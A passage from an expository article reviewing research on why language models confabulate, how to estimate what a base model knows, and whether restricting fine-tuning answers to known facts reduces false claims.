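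The threshold can apply to whole answers or to single tokens. A threshold on whole answers penalizes long ones, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer with a probability below 0.001. A threshold on single tokens avoids this, and developers have long used such thresholds when generating text. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain this practice by treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution that gives every word a little probability. Training encourages the nearly uniform part, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero. Cutting off improbable words then amounts to estimating the support of the true distribution, which is the distribution of what people write, whether or not it is correct.

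A fixed threshold doesn't suit every context. With a threshold of 0.0003, the model GPT-2 can continue "My name" in several sensible ways. After "The", thousands of words are plausible, and most of them fall below any practical threshold. Hewitt and colleagues therefore lower the threshold when the distribution is more spread out, using

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h))

where h is the entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of its spread, and ε is about 0.0009. Human judges found long documents generated this way more plausible than those from earlier methods. That is a result about plausibility, not about factual accuracy.

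### Probable text is not known text

Suppose someone asks a base model for an obscure person's birthday. The model divides a probability of 0.999 evenly among 365 dates, about 0.0027 each, and gives the remaining 0.001 to "I don't know". The numbers are invented, but one would expect this pattern from text in which people often state birthdays and seldom write that they don't know one. A threshold of 0.002 allows every date but excludes "I don't know". A threshold of 0.0005 allows every answer, and a threshold of 0.003 allows none.

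*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes the general problem that no threshold can remove a bad token and keep a good one if the model gives the bad one a higher probability. The paper's remedy is for errors from the limited capacity of a model's final layer, but the birthday probabilities contain no such error. The adjustable threshold from Hewitt and colleagues doesn't help either. If each date counts as one word, the guesses are so evenly spread that the threshold falls to about 0.00008. The threshold is lowest when the model is most uncertain, which suits a story that can go on in many ways but not a question about a birthday, which has only one right answer.

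A base model can do well by the standard of pretraining and still make factual errors. OpenAI argues that the usual pretraining loss pushes a model toward calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text, and that a base model that never made errors would be badly calibrated. In this analysis, when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. "I don't know" counts as a valid response, but training a model to imitate the text doesn't push it to use that response more often than the text does.

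A known birthday differs from a guessed one in how the model spreads probability over different answers. For Einstein's birthday, nearly all of it should go to one date. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to open-domain questions and compared them by meaning. For base models, the frequency of an answer was a good guide to its chance of being correct. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did reasoning step by step before answering. These findings favor measuring knowledge on the base model, with short direct answers.

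### Three estimates of what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, estimate what a model knows by asking it the same question many times. Their method, SLiCK, uses ten prompts, each with a different set of four example questions and answers followed by the question being tested. For each prompt, the base model gives one greedy answer (taking the most likely token at every step) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). The 170 answers are used to place each fact in one of four categories. The shares below are for the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, on questions built from the database Wikidata.

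| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
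| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A single right answer in 170 keeps a question out of the Unknown category, so some questions are kept out by lucky guesses. With the obscure birthday, 160 evenly spread guesses include the right date more than a third of the time. In the McGrew example, the model's other answers were film director, actor and musician, and a model that runs through common occupations will eventually reach journalist. Kang and colleagues use a similar score for their trivia questions. They sample 12 answers to each question from the base model and call the question unfamiliar if the number of wrong answers exceeds a threshold.

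Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) needs no repeated questions. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, developed it to flag doubtful claims in text that a model has already written. They point out that a word can have a low probability because the model might have made a different kind of claim at that point, because it might have used a synonym, or because it is unsure of the fact. Only uncertainty about the fact matters for accuracy. They therefore compare the chosen word with the model's likeliest alternatives and compute

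CCP = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradictory meaning))

A separate classifier decides whether each alternative means the same as the original word, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a model continues "She trained as a" with "doctor" (0.36), "physician" (0.24), "lawyer" (0.15) or "teenager" (0.25). "Physician" means the same as "doctor", "lawyer" contradicts it, and "teenager" is excluded because it begins a different claim. The CCP of "doctor" is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8, although its raw probability is 0.36. A claim's score is the product of the values for all its words, with words such as "the" counting as 1.

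In the birthday example, every date has a CCP of 1/365, since all the other dates contradict it. "I don't know" is not a rival claim about the date, so it isn't counted in the ratio. A threshold on CCP can therefore reject every guess and still allow the model to say it doesn't know. In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged an incorrect number of Grammy awards, whereas raw probability flagged a true claim. On biographies from seven models in four languages, CCP identified false claims better than the simpler scores that Fadeeva and colleagues compared it with. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists CCP among the probability-based estimators that are now the usual baselines.

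Becker and colleagues object that CCP depends on how a claim is worded and where it appears in the text. Position matters because the score is conditioned on all the preceding text, so an invented claim that someone went to school in Leeds can score well if it follows an invented claim that they were born there.

Their own test removes the claim from its context. For each claim in a fine-tuning answer, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) writes five different questions that make sense on their own. The base model answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. The stronger model then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. With the default settings, the base model consistently recalls the claim if

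- at least two of the five questions get an answer that entails the claim, and
- at most two of the five get an answer that contradicts it.

The settings can also require more than one such answer per question. Becker and colleagues require support from more than one question in case one gives the answer away, and they tolerate some contradictions because questions are sometimes too vague. By this test, the base model Qwen3-4B could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge in a set of crowd-written answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers would also train it to assert the remaining fifth or so.

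The default rule is looser than the word "consistently" suggests. A claim can pass with two supporting answers and four contradictory ones, as long as the contradictions all come from two questions. The rule still handles pure guessing fairly well. The next table shows the results for a model that guesses evenly among the possible answers, assuming that each guess is independent and names one of them.

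| Estimate | 365 possible answers | Two possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLiCK | Known more than a third of the time | Almost always known |
| CCP | Score of 1/365 | Score of 1/2 |
| Consistent recall | Almost never known | Known about 10% of the time |

### How sharp is the boundary?

All three estimates can sort claims into known and unknown, but the result depends on the test's threshold. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also used SLiCK, with 20 prompts per fact, and placed 46.6% of its facts in the highest category and 15.8% in the lowest, compared with 24% and 36% in the original study. Calderon and colleagues define knowledge far more strictly. They ask four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse, collect eight answers to each, and require a majority of correct answers on every question. SLiCK classifies a fact as WeaklyKnown if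 one sampled answer in 160 is correct, which falls far short of this standard. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way split ignores partial knowledge.

Consistent answers can also be false. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in its greedy answer and all 15 sampled ones. They tested instruction-tuned models of nine sizes on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but the number of fully consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, can't catch such errors. On science questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranked a correct answer as more reliable than an inconsistent error 88% of the time, but more reliable than a consistent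 error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second model may help, since a large Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a consistent error.

These errors are not confabulations if the model learned them from its training text, and a constraint based on consistent recall would not remove them. The constraint could also remove a truth. If the base model consistently names the wrong city as a country's capital, the test will classify the right one as unknown and delete it from the training answer. The constraint would keep a falsehood only if the person who wrote the answer had made the same mistake as the model.

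A model may hold facts that it doesn't produce, which is a harder problem for any test based on answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and measuring the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to recognize correct answers. The experiments tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question.

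The probe found more knowledge than any score based on outputs, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked the right answer first in all eight pairs, compared with three for ranking by probability. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

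Such knowledge is hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the missing reference answers to the list, it reached 32.0%, because the probe could identify correct answers that the model had not produced in sampling. A test based on sampling would classify many of these facts as unknown and would correctly predict that the model will not state them.

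Calderon and colleagues found the same gap in much larger models without looking inside them. Even with intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts tested, nearly all of which they had stored. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed, but it directly recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, yet reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Rewording a question made no significant difference on average, so a few questions that ask about a fact in both directions may reveal more about a model's knowledge than five rewordings of one question.

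How much of this applies to a given model depends on its size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Becker and colleagues worked with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, where many of the facts that seem to be missing probably are missing. For GPT-5.2, by contrast, failed recall accounted for more than 70% of the errors, so a test that relies on direct answers would discard many claims the model has stored.

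Reasoning before answering can help a model recover some facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. In models built to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of these facts, compared with only 5 to 20% of facts that were not stored. But if a model can recover a claim only by reasoning, the claim is supported only when the fine-tuned model also reasons before it answers.

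## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts cause confabulation?

The answers used for fine-tuning usually contain some facts the base model never learned. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that imitating such answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Several groups have since tested this by varying the number of unknown facts in the training answers, and all found that unknown facts do harm. They disagree about how the harm occurs, partly because some counted facts the model lost and others counted answers it invented to questions it could never answer.

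### Schulman's hypothesis

Schulman treated the base model as a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that looks up those facts and puts them into words. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two of his examples. The first is a training question about the genre of *Star Wars*. The base model already has that fact, so the example only teaches it to give correct answers. The second is a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The training answer, *Solo*, is correct, but if the base model never learned of the film, it has nothing to look up, and the example teaches it to produce a title anyway.

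Neither people nor stronger models have access to what the base model has learned when they write training answers. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would confabulate more often.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have two results. The model may memorize that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that if training changes all the weights, the model might learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining. The other was that in OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, supervised models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that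 the supervised models' advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.

### Changing the share of unknown facts

A year later, Gekhman and colleagues still called the idea a conjecture, and they tested it in a controlled experiment using the SLiCK categories. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of factual questions, varying the share of Unknown questions, whose answers the base model never produced. They stopped training either when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), or after 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer.

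A larger share of Unknown examples always meant lower accuracy on new questions. But because the size of the training set was fixed, more Unknown examples also meant fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples and trained again. When accuracy was at its peak during training, deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the Unknown share.

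The timing matters because the model learned Unknown answers much more slowly. At the peak it had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Across all the runs, a simple linear formula predicted test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. On seven kinds of facts absent from the training set, the coefficients were 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U, so learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions.

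The most extreme run used only Unknown examples. Its accuracy, in percent, depended heavily on how well the base model had known the test question:

| Test questions | At the peak | After 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The whole decline comes from questions that the base model could answer at least some of the time. On Unknown questions the model was nearly always wrong at both points, so accuracy can't show whether it had become more willing to guess. The experiment confirmed that fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm, but the harm it measured was mostly lost knowledge, while Schulman's argument was about answering without knowledge. The loss appeared as the model memorized the new answers, and Goldberg had considered such memorization harmless.

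### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues looked directly at what a model does with questions it can't answer. Their explanation starts from the training loss. On a familiar question, the base model already associates the question with its answer, and training can build on that. On an unfamiliar one it has no useful association, but it can still lower its average loss by giving the same well-chosen response to all unfamiliar questions. They call this response a "blind guess" and define it as

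P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training target for example i, and L is the loss. P doesn't depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training answer, and the best P simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, guessing B and C equally often gives an average loss of log 2, or 0.69. Spreading the guess over A, B, C and D gives log 4, or 1.39. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

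They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One model was trained on answers spread evenly over A to D. The other was trained on answers that were spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. On familiar test questions, both models favored the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread and the second's toward half B and half C. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right option a probability below about 70%, which is a generous cutoff.

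The second experiment used short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, where a made-up answer is more like an invented biography than a preference for B and C is. It compared three ways of labeling the same kind of training data.

| Familiar training questions | Unfamiliar training questions | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | Right answer | More and more wrong answers |
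| Right answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Either, at random | Either, at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar ones |

The last two models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but only the one trained with those labels on unfamiliar questions learned to use them there, so their placement mattered. To learn this, the model must have been able to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Mistral 7B behaved the same way.

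Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, shown in the first row, led to the behavior Schulman predicted. However, the experiment had no run that left out the unfamiliar questions. A base model given a few sample questions and answers also guesses, so some of the guessing may come from pretraining. The comparison shows that training on unfamiliar examples can steer how a model responds to unfamiliar questions, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

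### Varying the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues ran a similar test on open-ended answers, where one response can mix known and unknown claims. They used crowd-written answers and the base model Qwen3-4B to make three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that required knowledge, all were known to the base model in one set, half in another and none in the third. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and for descriptions of 500 other entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automatic fact-checker split the responses into claims and compared each claim with retrieved evidence.

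| Known share in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Other entities refused | Supported claims on other entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 (51.8%) | 97 | 5,418 (84.7%) |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 (39.5%) | 45 | 5,806 (78.7%) |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 (39.1%) | 22 | 4,458 (79.0%) |

The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims in its biographies, compared with about 5,700 for the model trained only on unknown claims. Much of this reduction came from refusals to write a biography. The paper's main score counts a refusal as fully supported, and on that score the biographies improved from 38.4 to 69.9. Excluding refusals, the average score is about 47% for the model trained on known claims and 38% for the one trained on unknown claims. Even that gap may partly reflect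 differences in which people each model wrote about.

The middle and bottom rows barely differ in accuracy, so a training set with 50% unknown claims did about as much harm as one with only unknown claims. If harm grew steadily with the unknown share, the 50% run's accuracy would have been about halfway between the top and bottom rows.

The refusals fit the blind-guess account well. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, which came from prompts for which the base model had too little knowledge left to build an answer. Prompts beyond the model's knowledge therefore nearly always came with a refusal in the 100% set, while most of those in the other two sets came with a confident answer. Under Kang and colleagues' hypothesis, we would expect many refusals from the model trained on the 100% set and few from the other two.

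Becker and colleagues did not control the length of the training answers. Unknown claims are scarcer than known ones, so the answers in the 0% set contained fewer claims. This probably doesn't explain the result, because longer training answers would presumably encourage longer biographies with more room for error, yet the model trained on the longest answers made the fewest unsupported claims. A more serious problem is that removing everything the model knows from an answer leaves odd text, and training on it may harm the model for reasons other than the unknown facts. The ablation also covers only one base model and one dataset.

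### Interference between similar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause: learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of similar old ones. They count a wrong answer as a "hallucination" only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on simple facts, such as which country a place is in. Before fine-tuning, the model always got 8,000 of these facts right and never got the other 8,000 right. They tested it on other facts of the same kinds that the base model always got right. Accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was picking up the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model began to learn the new facts. In a control run that used only known facts, accuracy stayed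 at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85 to 86%, compared with 95 to 97% in their control runs.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer regardless of knowledge, as Schulman argued. The model might run out of room for facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To distinguish between these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak. With random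 identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points for any number of facts from a thousand to a million.

If the model had run out of capacity, a million facts should have caused similar damage with either kind of name. An intermediate test with 10,000 facts replaced one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. The loss rose with the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

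| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made entirely from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues model factual memory as a table that pairs an internal vector k for each subject with its answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of any candidate answer for an old subject by

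η · (effect on that answer) · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and the last factor measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" pushes up the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena itself, and that Milan's vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's. "Greece" then gains 0.7 for Milan too. If "Italy" was ahead by only 0.5 and its own score stays the same, the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, "Italy" would have stayed ahead.

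The model correctly predicts the order of the four conditions but not the size of the effects. In its formula for many new facts, interference depends on the number of facts times their average squared overlap. With the similarities in the table as overlaps, the formula predicts about 40 times as much interference from a million random identifiers as from 10,000 name-like places. In the experiment, the random identifiers did less than half as much damage as the places. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative.

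The losses were also much smaller with ordinary training data. Fine-tuning the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, first raised its accuracy on 229 well-known facts from 82% to 87%, then lowered it to just under 80%. At that point, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly than the base model.

### Attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of them through further pretraining. Half of those 2,000 supplied the known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half were kept for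 testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

When all the training questions about one attribute, such as a person's major, concerned people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it did know. Accuracy also fell somewhat on the other three attributes and on real questions from Wikidata. The harm depended heavily on the mix of known and unknown people within each attribute. A small number of questions about unknown people's majors did little harm if the training set also included questions about known people's majors, but the same number did severe harm without them.

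Dang and colleagues then measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name just before giving the answer. The larger the unknown share, the less it attended to the name. This may be because an unfamiliar name doesn't help predict the answer, while the rest of the question ("What major did … study?") is enough to produce a plausible major. An answer that doesn't depend on the name is very close to Kang and colleagues' blind guess, but here it appeared on questions about people the model had already learned about.

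Accuracy fell more on test questions whose wording was closer to the questions used to teach unknown facts. When a test question shared about 90% or more of its tokens with those questions, accuracy fell by 17 to 19%, even if the meaning was different. When it shared only 52 to 62%, accuracy fell by 6 to 7%, even if the meaning was the same. Kaplan and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied the names, so their result is compatible with this one.

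It is less certain whether reduced attention causes the errors. Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before fine-tuning, and this prevented much of the accuracy loss. But on the Wikidata questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty. Their explanation is that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty blocks that increase too. If accuracy can rise while attention to the name falls, reduced attention can't fully explain the errors.

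Another of their experiments suggests that the old facts were still in the weights. They trained a model on unknown facts and then on known facts about other people, which made up the last 20% of the data. Accuracy on the test people, whom fine-tuning had never mentioned, came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. If the new facts had erased the old ones, facts about other people could not have restored them. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure of recall.

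### Lost knowledge and invented answers

Kaplan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew before fine-tuning, and nearly all the losses that Gekhman and colleagues measured were also on such facts. Kang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues also asked questions that the model could never have answered. Losses on known facts can be serious even if the model has become no more willing to guess, and guessing on questions it could never have answered can be common even if it has forgotten nothing.

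This limits the argument against Schulman's hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues reason that if fine-tuning only taught the model to always answer, name-like places and random identifiers should do equal damage. That is good evidence that a habit of answering doesn't explain why the model forgets where Milan is, but the model could still have the habit, because a model that always answers can still be right about Milan. To test for the habit, we would need to ask both models about real villages that neither had ever learned about, and give them a way to decline.

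The two failures can also combine. Interference leaves a model with more questions it can't answer, and the training examples influence how it responds to those questions. A model that can no longer recall which country Milan is in could say that it isn't sure, but its 16,000 training questions all come with an answer, so it has no example of doing so.

A support constraint based on parametric knowledge should work well to prevent the loss of existing knowledge, since the control trained only on known facts lost almost none. But the constraint is stricter than necessary. The random identifiers did little damage even though they were as far outside the model's knowledge as the name-like places, and Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the harm just by stopping training early. The constraint is also no use to a developer who wants the model to learn new facts.

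The case for using a support constraint alone against invented answers is weaker. It removes examples of answering without knowledge, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead. The robot at the ledge could still take the ramp when the constraint ruled out the jump, but a question about an unknown birthday has no supported date, so the model must be allowed to answer "I don't know." Becker and colleagues' training sets all included refusals, so their results are evidence for training on known claims and refusals together.

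The constraint's threshold also matters, because admitting only the best-known facts can make the model lose some of the knowledge that is hardest for it to recall. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model sometimes got right, overall accuracy was 43.6%, versus 40.5% when they trained only on HighlyKnown facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' control run, training only on facts that the model always got right reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to under 5%, while accuracy stayed at about 14% in the run that included unknown facts.

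## Does limiting training answers to known facts help?

Restricting training answers to facts the base model already knows is the closest equivalent in supervised fine-tuning to a support constraint. In tests on small models, it reduces false claims, though much of the measured gain comes from the models answering fewer questions. Unlike the robot's constraint, the restriction stops applying once training ends. One model that Becker and colleagues trained this way still described Glaceon, a wingless Ice-type Pokémon, as a flying creature with blue wings. Of the 21 claims in that description that a fact-checker could settle, 15 were false.

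### Four ways to rewrite one answer

Becker and colleagues' training data include a crowd-written answer to "What is dark matter?" that correctly puts dark matter at about 85% of all matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen3-4B, gave 27% in all ten of its answers to questions about this share. Dark matter makes up 27% of the universe's total mass and energy, so the model's answers probably reflect a mix-up between the two shares.

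For requests that need facts, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the human answer in the training data with one that the base model writes after seeing several similar questions with their human answers. Requests that need no facts, such as one for a story about a pig, keep the human answer. The full method adds a second stage of training on preferences, but only the first, supervised stage restricts the training answers.

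*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT-cut, which starts from the human answer. The method splits each answer into claims and scores every claim by its claim-conditioned probability under the base model. It removes the lowest-scoring quarter of claims in the whole dataset, and another language model joins the rest into fluent text. Unless someone adjusts this threshold, the method removes as many claims for a base model that has learned nearly all the facts in the data as for one that has learned very few.

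Becker and colleagues added two methods of their own. Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer, but it first has the model expand that answer. GPT-4o mini then splits the result into claims, checks each against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the confirmed ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer, and GPT-5 mini removes the claims that the base model doesn't consistently recall when questioned, with as few changes as possible. In both methods, the rewriting model can return a refusal if too little remains.

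| Method | Starting text | Claims kept | Dark matter's share of all matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | Base model's answer | All | Probably 27%, which is false |
| UNIT-cut | Human answer | Those with a high enough probability | Probably omitted |
| Evidence Rewrite | Base model's answer | Those that Wikipedia confirms | Probably omitted |
| Recall Rewrite | Human answer | Those the base model recalls | Omitted |

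Only the last row is an actual result. The others follow from how each method works and from the base model's tendency to output 27%.

Recall Rewrite removed a true statement here because the model's output contradicted it. It also replaced an answer that correctly identified some lyrics as coming from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" with a refusal, because the base model attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" ten times out of ten. Training the model to refuse seems reasonable when it is confidently wrong about a question.

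### Results on one small model

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original human answers to 3,468 prompts and on each method's versions of them, with the same training settings. They then tested factual accuracy on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, the set of 500 other entities from their known-share experiment. The bracketed percentages are the shares of claims that the evidence supported, excluding refusals.

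| Training answers | WildHalu refusals | WildHalu supported claims | Biography refusals | Biography supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, unchanged | 2 | 8,059 (76.6%) | 4 | 5,061 (36.0%) |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 (73.0%) | 6 | 5,066 (34.0%) |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 (81.2%) | 3 | 5,043 (45.1%) |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 (80.1%) | 6 | 3,663 (42.3%) |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 (84.2%) | 252 | 2,561 (56.2%) |

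Recall Rewrite has the highest accuracy on both tests but makes the fewest true claims. UNIT-cut improves accuracy less but hardly changes the number of supported claims. Judging from the shares, it made about 2,900 fewer unsupported claims than ordinary fine-tuning in the biographies and about 600 fewer on WildHalu.

In Wu, Ni and colleagues' own experiments, UNIT-cut raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and training data they tried, by up to 21 points on biographies. The results on coverage were less favorable. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore truthfulness, rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers less informative in every case, and Qwen 2.5 14B's more informative in some cases and less in others.

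Whether Recall Rewrite is preferable to UNIT-cut depends on the test. On the biographies, switching from UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite removes about 4,100 unsupported claims and loses about 2,500 supported ones, so the switch makes sense if a false claim is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a true claim is good. On WildHalu, the switch removes only about 700 unsupported claims and loses nearly 2,000 supported ones, so a false claim would have to be almost three times as bad as a true claim is good.

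### How much of the gain is caution?

Becker and colleagues' main score, FActScore, counts refusals as fully supported, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Recall Rewrite scored 76.4 on the biographies, compared with 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but it refused to write half of them. Without the refusals, its average drops to about 52, while ordinary fine-tuning stays at about 34.

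Those two averages cover different people, since Recall Rewrite skips the obscure ones. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models on the 248 people that both wrote about. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of claims that were true rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller gain than the 20 points in the table. On WildHalu entities that both models described, that share rose from about 79% to 84%.

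The same problem affects the comparison with UNIT-cut, which refused only three biographies. If UNIT-cut also does 12 or 13 points better on the 248 easier people, as ordinary fine-tuning does, it would match Recall Rewrite's accuracy on them. No one has reported a comparison of the two methods on those 248 people.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Becker and colleagues kept the filter unchanged but cut the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training set from 302 to 100. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That share is slightly below UNIT-cut's, and the model made 2,989 supported claims, compared with UNIT-cut's 5,043. On WildHalu, its share was 82.8%, still slightly above UNIT-cut's. More than half of the biography gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the extra refusals in the training set.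 A stricter filter recovered some of the gain with 100 refusals. Requiring three supporting questions instead of two, each with both answers correct, raised the biography share to 49.8% and the number of supported claims to 3,198.

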